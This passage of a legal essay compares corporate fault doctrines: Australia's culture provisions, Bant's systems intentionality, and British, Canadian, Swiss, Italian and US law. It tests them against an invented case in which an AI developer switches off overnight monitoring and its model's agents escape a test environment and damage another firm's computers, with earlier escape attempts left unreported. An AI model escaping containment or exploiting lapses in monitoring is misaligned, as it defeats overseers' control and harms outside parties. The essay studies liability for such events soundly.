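In June 2015 an Australian senator asked the securities regulator, ASIC, whether anyone had successfully prosecuted a company under the culture provisions. ASIC's chairman thought there might have been cases outside company law and promised to check. ASIC later replied in writing that it knew of no prosecutions, "successful or unsuccessful" (Senate Economics Legislation Committee, *Answers to Questions on Notice*, 2015).

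That September, a Tasmanian court heard a case against Mures Fishing, a fishing company charged with dishonestly influencing a Commonwealth official. Prosecutors alleged that the company had failed to create a culture requiring compliance with the law (route (d)). Chief Justice Blow directed the jury to acquit. The culture provisions did not apply because section 12.3 covers only intention, knowledge and recklessness, and the fault element in this offence was dishonesty. The judge also found it "curious" that a single rule or policy could amount to a corporate culture, and criticised Parliament's grammar.

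This was the only case on the provisions that the Law Reform Commission knew of in 2020. Federal prosecutors told the Commission that some of their cases at the time relied on the concept, but none seems to have produced a leading judgment on what it means.

The test's difficulty only partly explains the lack of cases. Parliament excluded Part 2.5 from the financial services chapter of the Corporations Act and from competition law, which together cover much of the serious misconduct of large companies. Most federal statutes instead attribute to a company the state of mind of any employee acting within their authority, which lawyers know how to prove. In addition, most corporate defendants in Australia are small companies, for which a prosecutor can usually identify a guilty director. The lack of cases is therefore little guide to whether a jury would accept evidence of culture, and companies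 and prosecutors have to guess.

### The Commission's repairs, and what Parliament did

The Commission's 2020 report was sympathetic to the idea and critical of the drafting. It gave the government two options.

Option 1 would keep the culture test but amend it. It would remove route (d), on the view that a prosecutor should not have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company lacked a hypothetical culture. It would replace "commission of the offence" with "relevant physical element", so that a company's guilt no longer depended on an individual's. The definition of culture would refer to attitudes, policies and rules in the plural, to meet the Chief Justice's complaint. In route (b), any employee acting within their authority would replace the high managerial agent, and the company would have a defence of reasonable precautions.

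Option 2 dropped culture as a means of proving fault. The company would be responsible for the state of mind of any employee, officer or agent acting within their authority, unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Culture would be relevant only as part of that defence.

The Commission left the choice between Options 1 and 2 to the government. Most of those who commented on the culture test wanted to keep it. The main argument for Option 1 is that a prosecutor could succeed without a witness willing to testify against an employer. Option 2 is favoured mainly because people already understand it, but it requires one or more employees to have had the guilty state of mind, so it would be of little use in a case where nobody did.

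Parliament has so far adopted the idea only in narrower statutes. Since July 2024, a culture can establish a company's state of mind under the federal Work Health and Safety Act if it "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the conduct constituting the offence", in the words of the *Regulatory guide* from Comcare, the federal work safety regulator. This is close to the Commission's Option 1. The culture need only lead to the conduct, rather than to an offence, and the lack of a compliance culture cannot itself establish the company's state of mind. The same reforms created an offence of industrial manslaughter, with a fine of up to A$18 million for a company.

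New South Wales has a similar provision. According to HWL Ebsworth's *Corporate state of mind and safety culture*, its definition covers "one or more" attitudes, policies, rules or practices. A single bad practice is now plainly enough, which settles the Chief Justice's puzzle in the opposite way from the Commission. In 2024, the Australian Capital Territory government put forward a bill to do much the same. The ACT Legislative Assembly's *Workplace Legislation Amendment Bill 2024 Explanatory Statement* (2024) explicitly states the purpose, which is that the person who did the act need not be the person with the guilty mind.

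### Is culture too vague to convict on?

Robert French, a former Chief Justice of Australia, called the Code's definition of culture "extraordinarily wide and vague". One rule in one department counts as a culture under the Code, whereas the word ordinarily means the attitudes that predominate in an organisation.

Lawyers usually want a criminal law to give fair warning of what would break it, and section 12.3 doesn't tell a company which attitudes are criminal. But the section is an attribution rule and creates no offence. An employee must still have done something that the criminal law forbids, such as bribing an official, and the company had fair warning of that. This reply is weaker on Colvin's reading, since the company could then be guilty even if no employee was, and it would have to work out for itself which of its habits a jury might later regard as reckless. Allens argued in its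 submission to the Commission that the meaning of culture was "coming of age" after several inquiries into Australian banks, so the old complaint of uncertainty was no longer persuasive.

Large companies also have several cultures, so a developer may have a scrupulous security team and a careless product team. The Code therefore lets the prosecutor rely on the culture of the part where the offence happened, and judges have readily done something similar at sentencing. In two cases where shipping companies admitted taking part in a cartel, Justice Wigney found that people in the relevant part of each company knew about the conduct well enough for it to look like part of the culture. However, one bad team can make the whole company guilty even if head office worked hard to prevent the offence, because due diligence is no defence to the culture routes. The reasonable precautions defence in the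 newer work safety law may be a better compromise.

The Code does not punish a company for bad attitudes unless someone has committed the physical part of an offence, just as the criminal law does not punish a person for bad attitudes until they act on them. This answers most of the objection that some people have to punishing attitudes, but leaves a worry about evidence. Staff talk loosely, and a prosecutor with access to a million chat messages can find a callous joke in almost any firm. Australian judges have been fairly sensible about this when deciding penalties. They distinguish isolated misconduct from pervasive disregard for the law, and a façade of compliance from genuine compliance. Even so, in a 2020 case about a financial planning company, Justice Lee called a culture of compliance "an amorphous concept".

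People told the Commission that a confused jury might acquit because there are so many steps between proving a culture and proving a state of mind. Penny Crofts, a law professor, added that a company's culture may have changed by the time of the trial. Both objections concern proof, and they seem to me stronger than the objections of principle.

### Manslaughter in Britain, negligence in Canada

Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 replaced the rule that had defeated the ferry and Southall prosecutions. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. No individual need be guilty of an offence, but the way senior management managed or organised those activities must be a substantial element in the breach.

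Under section 8 of the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, the jury must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety law, how seriously, and how great a risk of death this posed. It may also consider whether "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" within the organisation were likely to have encouraged the failure or produced tolerance of it. The verbs resemble those in Australia's Criminal Code, but culture has a smaller role in the UK Act. It helps the jury decide how bad a breach was and does not substitute for a state of mind, because gross negligence does not require one.

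In 2011, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings became the first company convicted, after a trench collapsed and killed a young geologist who worked for the small firm. The judge fined it £385,000. There seem to have been dozens of convictions since, mostly of small and medium-sized firms. That is disappointing for a law that Parliament passed with ferry and railway companies in mind. The senior management test may be part of the reason, because it favours large firms in much the same way as the identification doctrine does.

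Canada changed its law in 2004, after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners in 1992 and prosecutors failed to convict anyone. Section 22.1 of its Criminal Code, which applies to offences of negligence, sets two requirements. First, the conduct of one employee, or the combined conduct of several, must amount to the offence. Second, the senior officer responsible for that area of work, or the senior officers collectively, must have departed markedly from the care that could have prevented it. MLT Aikins' *Safety systems on trial* notes that a court can therefore convict because of failures in policy, training and supervision that cannot be explained by any one person's conduct.

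For offences of knowledge or intent, section 22.2 still requires a senior officer with a guilty mind. Canadian judges have defined "senior officer" broadly, though, and in one case the term covered a site supervisor.

The United Steelworkers, which campaigned for the change, counted criminal negligence charges over about 29 incidents up to April 2025, against 17 corporations and 22 individuals, in *Corporate Criminal Liability: 2004-2025*. Seven of the corporations had been convicted, with fines from $1,000 to $1.4 million before surcharges. The union blames the low numbers on police and prosecutors who regard workplace deaths as a matter for safety regulators. Lawson Lundell's *J. Cote and Son Excavating Ltd* reports that the Supreme Court of British Columbia has since sentenced an eighth company, J. Cote and Son Excavating, over a wall that fell on a pipe-layer in 2012.

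Courts notice a company's culture even though section 22.1 doesn't mention it. A Quebec court convicted CFG Construction after a truck with faulty brakes killed its driver, and remarked on the company's indifferent attitude to maintenance and safety rules. Regulators had warned the company before.

### Disorganisation in Switzerland and Italy

Under Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code, a company is liable for a crime committed in the course of its business if its poor organisation makes it impossible to attribute the crime to any particular person. The maximum fine is five million francs. For a short list of offences, including bribery and money laundering, a company that failed to take all reasonable organisational measures to prevent the offence is liable whether or not an individual is too.

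Swiss law comes close to pure organisational fault, but the Federal Supreme Court limited it in a 2016 case about PostFinance, the financial arm of the Swiss post office. A customer had withdrawn 4.6 million francs in cash, and the prosecution blamed the company's weak controls against money laundering. The court upheld an acquittal because nobody had proved that an employee committed money laundering with the required intent. A badly organised company can be liable even if the offender is never identified, but there must have been a crime.

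Italy's Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 also covers only listed offences. A company is liable when its managers or staff commit one of them in its interest or to its advantage, even if investigators never identify the offender. It can avoid liability by showing that it had adopted and effectively implemented an "organisational model", a documented system for preventing that kind of offence, with an independent body to supervise it. Many Italian firms have written such models. Courts judge a company's organisation more explicitly under this decree than under other statutes. To decide whether a firm effectively implemented its model, a court needs much the same evidence as it would to judge the firm's culture.

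### Failure to prevent

Britain's Bribery Act 2010 made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery by people who work on its behalf. Once the prosecution proves the bribe, the company must prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Under official guidance on the Act, top managers should foster a culture in which bribery is never acceptable, so a company's culture can affect whether its defence succeeds. Parliament later added similar offences for failing to prevent people from helping others to evade tax and, from September 2025, for failing to prevent fraud by people working for large organisations.

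Australia copied the bribery offence in 2024. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Combatting Foreign Bribery) Act 2024*, a company can be guilty even if no court has convicted the person who paid the bribe, and the fine can reach a tenth of its annual turnover. HSF Kramer's *The foreign bribery reforms are in* (2025) describes the liability as absolute, which is correct in the sense that the prosecution does not have to prove that the company was at fault.

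Procedures on paper are a risky defence. In 2018 an English jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, of failing to prevent bribery. The firm had argued that a company of its size needed no elaborate anti-bribery policy. Failure-to-prevent offences are much easier to prosecute than an offence based on a company's culture would be, but they apply only where a person working for the company has committed the underlying crime. The senior manager rule in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has the same limit.

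### The invented case

If prosecutors charged the AI developer in Australia with recklessly damaging the outside firm's computers, they would present the launch bonuses, the closed warnings and the decision to switch off monitoring under route (c), as practices in the part of the company that ran the test. Of the statute's verbs, "led to" would suit their case best, because without the pressure to launch, C's team would have kept the monitors on.

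The developer would reply that these practices made its staff careless about testing, but that none of them favoured damaging other people's computers. The statutory factors support the developer. C might well have expected a senior manager to approve of switching off the monitors, but not of attacking another company. The closed warnings would count as earlier authorisation only if those tests had done similar damage. Route (d) avoids the causal problem, but the prosecution would still have to show that the lack of that culture amounted to permission.

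The outcome then depends on which reading of section 12.3 is right. The prosecution fails on the Attorney-General's Department's reading, because A, B and C were not reckless. On Colvin's reading, a jury could convict if it found that the developer habitually ran serious risks in its tests to launch on time. The prosecution would be much easier if C had suspected that the model might get out and switched off the monitors anyway. C would then be reckless, and the prosecution could use the culture to attribute C's recklessness to the developer.

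The Code produces a better result in the case of the careful developer, where one engineer hid all three facts. That company would be guilty under respondeat superior but probably not under section 12.3, because the engineer was not senior and the culture discouraged what the engineer did.

Australia's real computer offences are narrower than the invented one. The main offence of impairing data requires the defendant to know that the modification was unauthorised. Nobody at the developer knew that the agents were modifying anything, so even Colvin's reading might not be enough.

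Section 12.4 fits the facts best, because the developer had no adequate system for passing what A, B and C knew to someone who could put it together. But it applies only to offences of negligence, and those mostly concern death and injury. Suppose the damaged computers belonged to a hospital and a patient died. In Britain, a jury could ask whether the way senior managers had run the developer's testing was a substantial element in a gross breach, and could consider the bonuses and closed warnings under section 8. In Canada, a jury could combine the engineers' conduct and then ask whether the responsible senior officers had fallen markedly short of the expected standard of care. Neither jury would need to find that anyone knew of the danger. The prosecution would have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty, and in Britain this would be a new question for software that nobody meant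 to release.

Swiss and Italian prosecutors would have more trouble. Italy's list of offences includes damage to computer systems, but only when it is intentional. The three engineers have been identified, and they are known to have intended no damage.

### Reaching a developer in California

For most of these laws, where the harm happens matters more than where the developer is based. Australian courts can try a federal offence if its result occurs in Australia, and the computer offences reach further. The British manslaughter statute covers companies incorporated anywhere if the fatal injury happens in the United Kingdom (or in a few other places, such as British ships). Canadian courts require a real and substantial link to Canada. Switzerland and Italy treat an offence as committed where its effects occur, and Italian courts have applied Decree 231 to foreign companies. The failure-to-prevent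 offences can also cover a Californian company with the required connection to the country, but only for bribery, tax evasion or fraud.

If the agents had damaged a firm in Sydney, an Australian prosecutor could at least bring the case. None of these statutes would normally apply to damage to a firm in Nevada, which would have to rely on American law, where culture can at most help prove some other basis for liability.

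A conviction abroad would also be hard to enforce. American courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's criminal fines, so a foreign court would need the developer to have offices, money or customers within its reach. The largest developers have these, and a company that sells to foreign governments and banks has other reasons to avoid a manslaughter conviction.

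## Reading intention from a company's systems

Colvin thinks a company can be reckless under section 12.3 even if nobody in it was. That reading needs an account of what makes a company reckless, and philosophers have offered several since the 1970s. In *Catching the corporate conscience*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant builds on their work to propose a legal test she calls systems intentionality, under which a company's state of mind lies in the systems, policies and practices it adopts. Australia's highest court used similar reasoning in 2024.

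### Views that no member holds

The American philosopher Peter French located a company's intentions in its internal decision structure, which consists of a chart showing who answers to whom and rules for recognising when a decision made along that chart is the company's own. Under one of those rules, the decision must carry out an established company policy. In French's example, the oil company Gulf joins a uranium cartel. One executive might vote for this out of ambition and another because of a bribe, but Gulf joins for the business reasons set out in its policies, even if none of the voters shared them.

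In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit reach a similar conclusion from a puzzle about majority voting. Suppose a three-member committee at the invented developer is deciding whether an overnight test is safe. All three members agree that it is safe only if the environment is sealed, the model is well behaved and the monitors are working, but each doubts a different one of these conditions.

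| | Sealed? | Well behaved? | Monitors working? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, most of the committee thinks it is met, yet every member thinks the test is unsafe because at least one condition has failed. If the committee decides by voting on the conditions, it will approve a test that every member thinks unsafe. If it votes only on whether the test is safe, it will block the test even though each condition has majority support. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure meeting a few modest requirements can always avoid such contradictions. To keep its views consistent, a group must sometimes hold one that most or all of its members reject. This is one of List and Pettit's reasons for treating some groups as agents that can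 deserve blame.

The paradox answers the objection that a group's view must always be the view of one of its members. But engineers A, B and C never voted on anything, so it doesn't show that their employer had any view about the test.

### Ethos and reaction

In 1991 the American legal scholar Pamela Bucy proposed that a company should be guilty only if its "corporate ethos" encouraged an employee or agent to commit the crime. Evidence of the ethos would include how closely the board watched compliance, whether staff could meet their targets lawfully, how the company trained and paid them, and what it had done about earlier offences. The drafters of Australia's culture provisions drew on her work and on that of French and the Australian lawyer Brent Fisse. Bucy's standard would protect the careful developer whose engineer hid the facts. It is less useful in the invented case, because it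 assumes that some employee committed a crime.

Fisse and the criminologist John Braithwaite, in *Corporations, Crime and Accountability* (1993), focused more on how a company behaves after the harm. Under Fisse's idea of reactive fault, a court would require a company whose staff had caused a prohibited harm to investigate it, deal with those responsible and fix the cause. A company that unreasonably failed to do this would be at fault. French defended a related moral principle in an essay on the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand flight into Mount Erebus in Antarctica. He thought that someone who causes harm unintentionally, and then refuses to change the behaviour that led to it, can become answerable for the original harm.

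Reactive fault is fairly easy to prove, because the court has told the company what it must do and can see whether it complies. But a developer that was careless before its agents escaped, and then did everything the court required, would have no reactive fault. Large companies can usually afford lawyers who will make sure they comply once a court is involved.

### The case for blaming only people

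Others think only people can be blamed. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that someone is morally responsible for an act only if they formed the intention and carried it out with a body they control. In his view, a company has no body, so people carry out all its acts and are responsible for them. He also worried that blaming companies would let guilty individuals escape.

This is persuasive in the Gulf example, since the executives chose the cartel and can answer for it. It is less satisfying in the invented case, where the engineers and managers each did something fairly minor. An individualist can accept that nobody deserves much blame for some disasters, and that the law should simply make the company pay, as strict liability would.

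Bant replies that strict liability condemns knowing wrongdoing too mildly, because a finding that a company is answerable for a harm is milder than a finding that it caused the harm knowingly. Australian courts also consider the company's state of mind when they set penalties, even for strict liability wrongs. The law already treats companies as persons and asks what they knew and intended, so she looks for a sensible way to answer those questions without trying to settle whether companies really have minds.

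### Recipes and pancakes

Bant compares a company's systems to a recipe. When a cook follows a cake recipe, an observer can tell that the cook means to bake a cake and knows what flour is. A company has no memory or brain of its own, so it has to work through operating procedures, sales scripts, automated payments and the like. Bant claims that these systems both reveal the company's intention and embody it. A court that has correctly described the system has therefore found the company's state of mind, without having to infer it from anything else. Bant illustrates how this might work for several states of mind, though the details would depend on how each legal system defines them:

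- A company *intends its conduct* when it runs a system, because people run systems for a purpose.
- It can *intend a result* if the system is apt to produce that result and always or usually does.
- It *knows* the core features that the system needs in order to work.
- It is *reckless* if it unreasonably runs a system despite an obvious risk, or despite repeated harm that it does nothing to correct.

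The system a company actually runs shows what it intends, even if its manual describes another. A cook who says the recipe is for cake but keeps producing pancakes, and starts to sell them, means to make pancakes. Missing steps are also evidence of intention, since leaving out a check can be as much a choice as including one.

Bant takes a real example from Australian financial firms. A public inquiry found that some had charged fees for services they never provided, and some had kept charging customers who had died. Executives said they had known nothing about it and blamed errors in old computer systems. Bant replies that a firm selling life insurance knows its customers will die, so if it sets up a system that takes money until somebody intervenes, builds in no check for deaths, and ignores complaints for years, it is knowingly taking money it has no right to.

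The main difference between systems and culture is that systems are easier to prove. A system is a chosen way of working, which a prosecutor can establish from training materials, scripts, pay schemes, contract terms and the way staff handle complaints. A culture, as the Criminal Code defines it, also includes attitudes. Bant thinks the culture provisions failed in court partly because nobody knew what evidence would prove a culture or how to infer a specific state of mind, such as knowledge, from one. Systems intentionality also differs from aggregation, because a court need not ask what any individual knew.

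The Law Commission for England and Wales considered both Australian ideas in 2022 and recommended neither for immediate reform. However, according to Bant and Faugno's *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality* (2024), it suggested that Parliament might try systems intentionality when creating or reforming specific offences.

### *Productivity Partners*

Captain Cook College sold online vocational courses in Australia, and the federal government lent students the fees. Once a course passed its "census date", the college could claim the fee and the student owed the government that amount plus 20 per cent. The college paid agents to recruit students and never met the students face to face. This created an obvious risk that agents would sign up people who couldn't do the course or didn't know they were taking on a debt.

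Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* describes two safeguards the college had against this. An admissions officer, rather than the agent, rang each student 48 hours after enrolment to check that they were suitable and understood the cost. Staff also monitored logins and, before the census date, withdrew students who were inactive and could not be reached. When enrolments fell, the college removed both safeguards, and the numbers of enrolments and unsuitable students rose quickly. The college claimed about A$54 million for unsuitable or unwitting students, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*.

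The consumer regulator sued under a law against unconscionable conduct in trade, which covers a "system of conduct" as well as single acts. The college argued that it had never intended the risks to come about. It lost at trial and on appeal, and in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) all seven judges of the High Court of Australia ruled against it. They held that removing safeguards against known risks to increase profit was unconscionable. The regulator did not have to prove that any individual had chosen unsuitable enrolments as a way of making money.

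Two judges went further and explained how a company can have a state of mind. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems", and cited Bant's work. Justice Edelman separately cited her too, but preferred the term "systems liability". He held that the law can treat a company as acting and intending as though its system were a natural person.

It is less certain how many of their colleagues agreed. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, says it is arguable that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones endorsed Gordon's analysis, and Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, says that they supported it. If they did, four of the seven judges accepted some version of the idea. Neither author counts the other three as supporters, and Bant calls the endorsement "necessarily partial and constrained".

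The decision is also a weaker test of the doctrine than it looks. A court can find conduct unconscionable because harm was reasonably foreseeable, so the judges did not need to find that the college intended it. The case led to civil penalties rather than a conviction. According to the High Court of Australia's official summary, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the college's acting chief executive, Mr Wills, was also at fault, because he knew the essential facts and took part in the wrong. So this leading case on organisational fault, like Bank of New England, may not have needed the doctrine. But Gordon and Edelman reasoned in general terms, and later courts could apply their reasoning outside consumer law.

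### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2016 to 2020, is a harder test of the theory. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The scheme instead divided a person's annual income by 26 and demanded money back if the average suggested an overpayment. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. If they had correctly claimed benefits while out of work, the scheme could still demand money they did not owe.

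Ministers and senior officials said they had not understood this, or that nobody had told them the scheme was unlawful. A federal judge thought they should have known averaging was unreliable, but thought it would be much harder to prove they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. The government settled that case without admitting liability.

Bant, in *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, treats the scheme as a thought experiment. She argues that the government as an organisation knew the scheme was automatic, relied on averages, and targeted people likely to have unstable incomes. These features were bound to produce false debts. The government had also removed the human checks that used to come after averaging, and made people disprove the debts, often with pay records from years before. It never appealed when a tribunal ruled against a debt, and because the tribunal published only its appeal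 decisions, these rulings stayed out of public view. Bant concludes that the government was at least reckless, and arguably meant to exploit vulnerable people to raise money.

The argument for recklessness is strong, particularly once complaints began to arrive. Her argument about knowledge depends on treating whatever was obvious from the scheme's design as something the government knew. But, as the judge pointed out, the fact that something was obvious usually proves only that a person should have known it. Diamantis's test for corporate knowledge has the same difficulty. The claim about purpose is weaker still, since the same features would appear in a scheme whose designers sincerely, and foolishly, believed they were recovering genuine overpayments. A royal commission, which had witnesses and documents, found evidence of "dishonesty and collusion" by individuals, which might show purpose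 better than the scheme's design does.

### An English version?

Cheong argues that English courts already reason implicitly about companies' systems. His examples are cases about whether a parent company owes a duty of care to people harmed by its subsidiary's activities, including villagers who blamed a Zambian copper mine for pollution and Nigerian communities affected by oil spills. The courts in these cases examine how far the parent's policies and supervision shaped what the subsidiary did. Cheong thinks *Productivity Partners* provides the terms to describe this reasoning, and that it is compatible with ordinary negligence and with treating each company as a separate legal person.

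He is probably right that these cases concern organisation more than individuals. But they are negligence cases, which do not require proof of a state of mind. In the Zambian and Nigerian cases, the Supreme Court decided only that the claims were arguable enough to proceed. An English prosecutor who had to prove recklessness would get little help from them.

### Accidents, habits and trained models

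Bant accepts that systems can fail by accident, as when an employee presses the wrong button or a programmer copies a rule into code wrongly. In a 2022 case, an Australian judge accepted that a coding error had led the financial firm AMP to charge fees for no service, but thought AMP more blameworthy because it had failed to notice and correct the error. Bant would require the company to show that there was a mistake, and she gives the excuse less weight the longer the system runs unchanged. This seems fair in a civil case. In a criminal trial, a court could reasonably ask the company to point to some evidence of a mistake, but requiring it to prove one would weaken the rule that the prosecution must prove guilt.

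The theory has more difficulty with systems that nobody designed. Bant finds intention in a system mainly because people adopt systems for a purpose, but a habit can spread through an office without anyone choosing it. She distinguishes a mere pattern, which doesn't show intention, from a practice, which is an accepted way of doing things that staff teach to newcomers. Gordon agreed that a system "may develop organically as a practice". Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people in control of the company. Bant worries that requiring such authority would bring back the search for a guilty executive and reward bosses for staying ignorant. She would accept tacit adoption, which a court could find in training, bonuses or a failure to correct the practice. That works when the company rewarded the habit. If it didn't, and no one in charge could easily have noticed, the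 company seems careless at most.

Robodebt's designers wrote down the rule that caused the harm, so anyone could see what it would do. AI developers instead set up a training process, and the resulting model may do things that none of them predicted and that they cannot find by reading its code. Bant and her colleague Jeannie Paterson treat automated systems as a company's tools, and look for the company's intentions in the systems' default settings, guiding parameters and overall design. With a trained model, these would show what the developer was aiming for, but they might not reveal that the model would try to escape.

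The theory is more useful for people's decisions about the model, such as what to reward in training, which tests to run, when to release it, and what to do when it misbehaves. A first escape attempt might surprise everyone, but if the developer records several attempts and carries on as before, Bant's account of recklessness applies in the ordinary way, because the company hasn't responded to repeated evidence of a risk.

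### Switching off the monitors

The invented developer, like Captain Cook College, removed a safeguard for commercial reasons. It had monitored its tests overnight because a model might do something dangerous while nobody was watching, and it switched the monitoring off to meet a launch date. On Bant's approach, a company that removes a safeguard knows what it was for, whatever the person who removed it was thinking. Her theory can therefore show that the developer decided to take the risk, which adding up the engineers' knowledge could not.

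An intention to damage other people's computers would be much harder to prove. The college made money from the unsuitable enrolments themselves, whereas the developer gained only from launching early, not from an escape. Recklessness is the more plausible charge, though the defence would have two good answers.

One objection is that switching the monitors off for a few nights is a lapse by C's team rather than a system. The college, by contrast, ran its weakened process for more than three months. Prosecutors would want records showing that other teams had also cut monitoring before launches and still collected their bonuses. Much would depend on how the court described the system. C's team departed from the system if the developer "tests models with round-the-clock monitoring", but followed it if the developer "drops safety checks when a launch is near". Bant says that a court should describe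 a system at a level of generality that suits the legal question, but this leaves judges and juries a great deal of discretion. Edelman's wording adds a further difficulty, because senior managers approved the bonuses but may never have approved switching off the monitors.

The other answer is that the developer thought the test environment was sealed. An unwatched model in a sealed environment is not an obvious danger to anyone outside. Engineer A knew about the internet connection, but Bant attributes to a company only the core features its system needs to work, and the test didn't need that connection. The connection was a defect, so the developer could plausibly call it a mistake.

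The two closed warnings might defeat this second answer. If they reported gaps in the environment or attempts by the model to escape it, the developer had notice of the danger and a practice of ignoring it. A jury applying Bant's approach could then find the developer reckless without deciding what any engineer knew. If the warnings concerned something else, such as inaccurate test scores, the case for recklessness would be much weaker.

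## Culture in negligence claims and punitive damages

The outside firm in the invented case can sue the developer for negligence without waiting for a prosecutor or showing what anybody at the developer knew or intended. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) sets out four things the firm would have to prove, each as more likely than not: the developer owed it a duty of care, the developer fell short of that duty, the shortfall caused the harm, and the law compensates that kind of harm.

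Safety culture is not itself an element of negligence. A developer with adequate precautions wins even if its staff are contemptuous of safety, and a conscientious developer loses if it missed an obvious precaution.

American courts define the duty of care broadly, so defendants seldom dispute it. The kind of harm could matter more, because courts compensate for damaged property and the losses that follow from it but often refuse claims for lost profits alone. The firm would want to show that the agents had damaged its computers, not just interrupted its business, but courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property.

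The parties would argue mostly about reasonable care, which means what a developer should do rather than what developers usually do. Choi argues that AI engineers can't plead ignorance of a common technique, though they need not keep up with unproven research. Following an industry standard is also no excuse, in his view, if the whole industry lags behind. He also thinks courts could judge developers by the customs of their profession, as they judge doctors, as long as experts disagree about best practice. That would help a developer whose competitors also leave models unmonitored at night.

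van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give an example very like the invented case. Researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages machines around the world. They think the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law, though in 2024 they knew of little or no case law on general-purpose models. They add that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

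Evidence about culture can help the firm show foreseeability and breach. The closed warnings would help to show that the harm was foreseeable if they concerned the model or its environment. The launch bonuses would help to show breach, but only indirectly. They suggest that the developer gave up a fairly cheap precaution to meet a launch date, but they don't prove that switching off the monitors was unreasonable.

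Choi finds it unpersuasive for a developer to argue that its model's behaviour was so unexpected that it broke the chain of causation, because only the general nature of the harm has to be foreseeable. A developer that builds a sealed environment for a model has foreseen that the model might get out.

The firm could claim that the developer itself was negligent, rather than relying on respondeat superior and one employee's carelessness. It would argue that a reasonable developer would have had some way to bring together what the three engineers knew. This direct claim comes close to organisational fault, since it could succeed even if every engineer had behaved sensibly. But it leads to the same compensation as any ordinary mistake. For a court to find that the developer behaved worse than that, the firm would have to prove a more serious kind of fault.

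### Gross negligence after Deepwater Horizon

American courts disagree about what gross negligence is. Some treat it as very bad carelessness, and others also require the defendant to have been aware of the risk. The difference mattered in the litigation over the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven men. Oil flowed from BP's Macondo well for 87 days.

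The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) describes what went wrong as BP prepared to leave the well. The crew was about to replace the heavy drilling mud, which held down the oil and gas, with much lighter seawater. They first had to run a pressure test to check that the cement had sealed the well. The test is pass-or-fail, and conflicting readings mean failure.

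The readings conflicted, but Don Vidrine, BP's supervisor on the rig, declared the test a success. About an hour later Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston, told him in effect that it couldn't count as a success. Their call ended at 9.02 p.m., about 36 minutes before the oil and gas rose past the point where the crew could still have easily prevented the disaster. Neither man ordered a new test, and at 9.14 Vidrine told the crew to carry on.

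Judge Carl Barbier, who tried the case without a jury, accepted the government's definition of gross negligence, which requires an extreme departure from reasonable care but no particular state of mind. In case a higher court preferred BP's stricter definition, he also found both men reckless. He used a civil definition of recklessness that is wider than the usual criminal one. Under it, a person can be reckless if they know, or have reason to know, facts that would make a reasonable person see a high risk, even if they don't see it themselves.

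Barbier then gave an alternative ground that depends less on individuals. He listed eight careless acts by BP, including drilling the last 100 feet with little safety margin, skipping a test of the cement, and using leftover material in a way that disturbed the pressure readings. BP made these three decisions for profit. He held that the eight acts together amounted to gross negligence and a conscious disregard of known risks.

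The English Court of Appeal refused to allow this kind of addition after the Southall rail crash. But Barbier's reasoning is weaker support for aggregation than it first appears. He had already found two individuals reckless and noted that they knew about the earlier decisions that had made the well more dangerous, so he did not have to combine facts held by people who had never spoken to each other.

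The broader challenge to how BP ran its operations failed. The parties had presented extensive evidence about process safety, meaning the systems a company uses to prevent major accidents rather than slips and falls. Barbier found that BP had such a system for the well and that, although it may have been imperfect, nobody had shown it to be defective or a cause of the blowout. The claimants won on the test and on specific engineering decisions.

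The finding of gross negligence still nearly quadrupled the maximum penalty under the Clean Water Act, from $1,100 a barrel. BP argued that it should pay the higher rate only if it had authorised or ratified its employees' conduct. Barbier disagreed, because in 1990 Congress had deliberately removed a requirement of senior involvement. He later found that about 3.19 million barrels counted towards the penalty, so the maximum at the ordinary rate would have been roughly $3.5 billion. BP settled for $5.5 billion.

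Lawyers for the outside firm could draw up a list like that of the eight acts, including the open internet connection, the escape attempts that nobody passed on, the missing monitors and the closed warnings. A court might well find that together these were an extreme departure from reasonable care. Recklessness would be harder to prove against A, B or C, since none of them had reason to know the other facts. Under Barbier's definition, the case against the managers who closed the warnings is stronger, since failing to read them carefully would be a poor excuse if the warnings described the danger.

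### Who must be at fault before the company pays extra

Punitive damages are money awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish conduct worse than carelessness. Barbier thought the conduct of BP's employees deserved them, but he held that BP did not have to pay them.

The reason was an attribution rule in maritime law as interpreted by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bound Barbier. Under that rule, a company pays punitive damages only if the reckless conduct came from corporate policy, or if an official with policy-making authority took part in it, approved it or later ratified it. Vidrine and Hafle had no policy-making authority, and Barbier found that their recklessness did not come from corporate policy.

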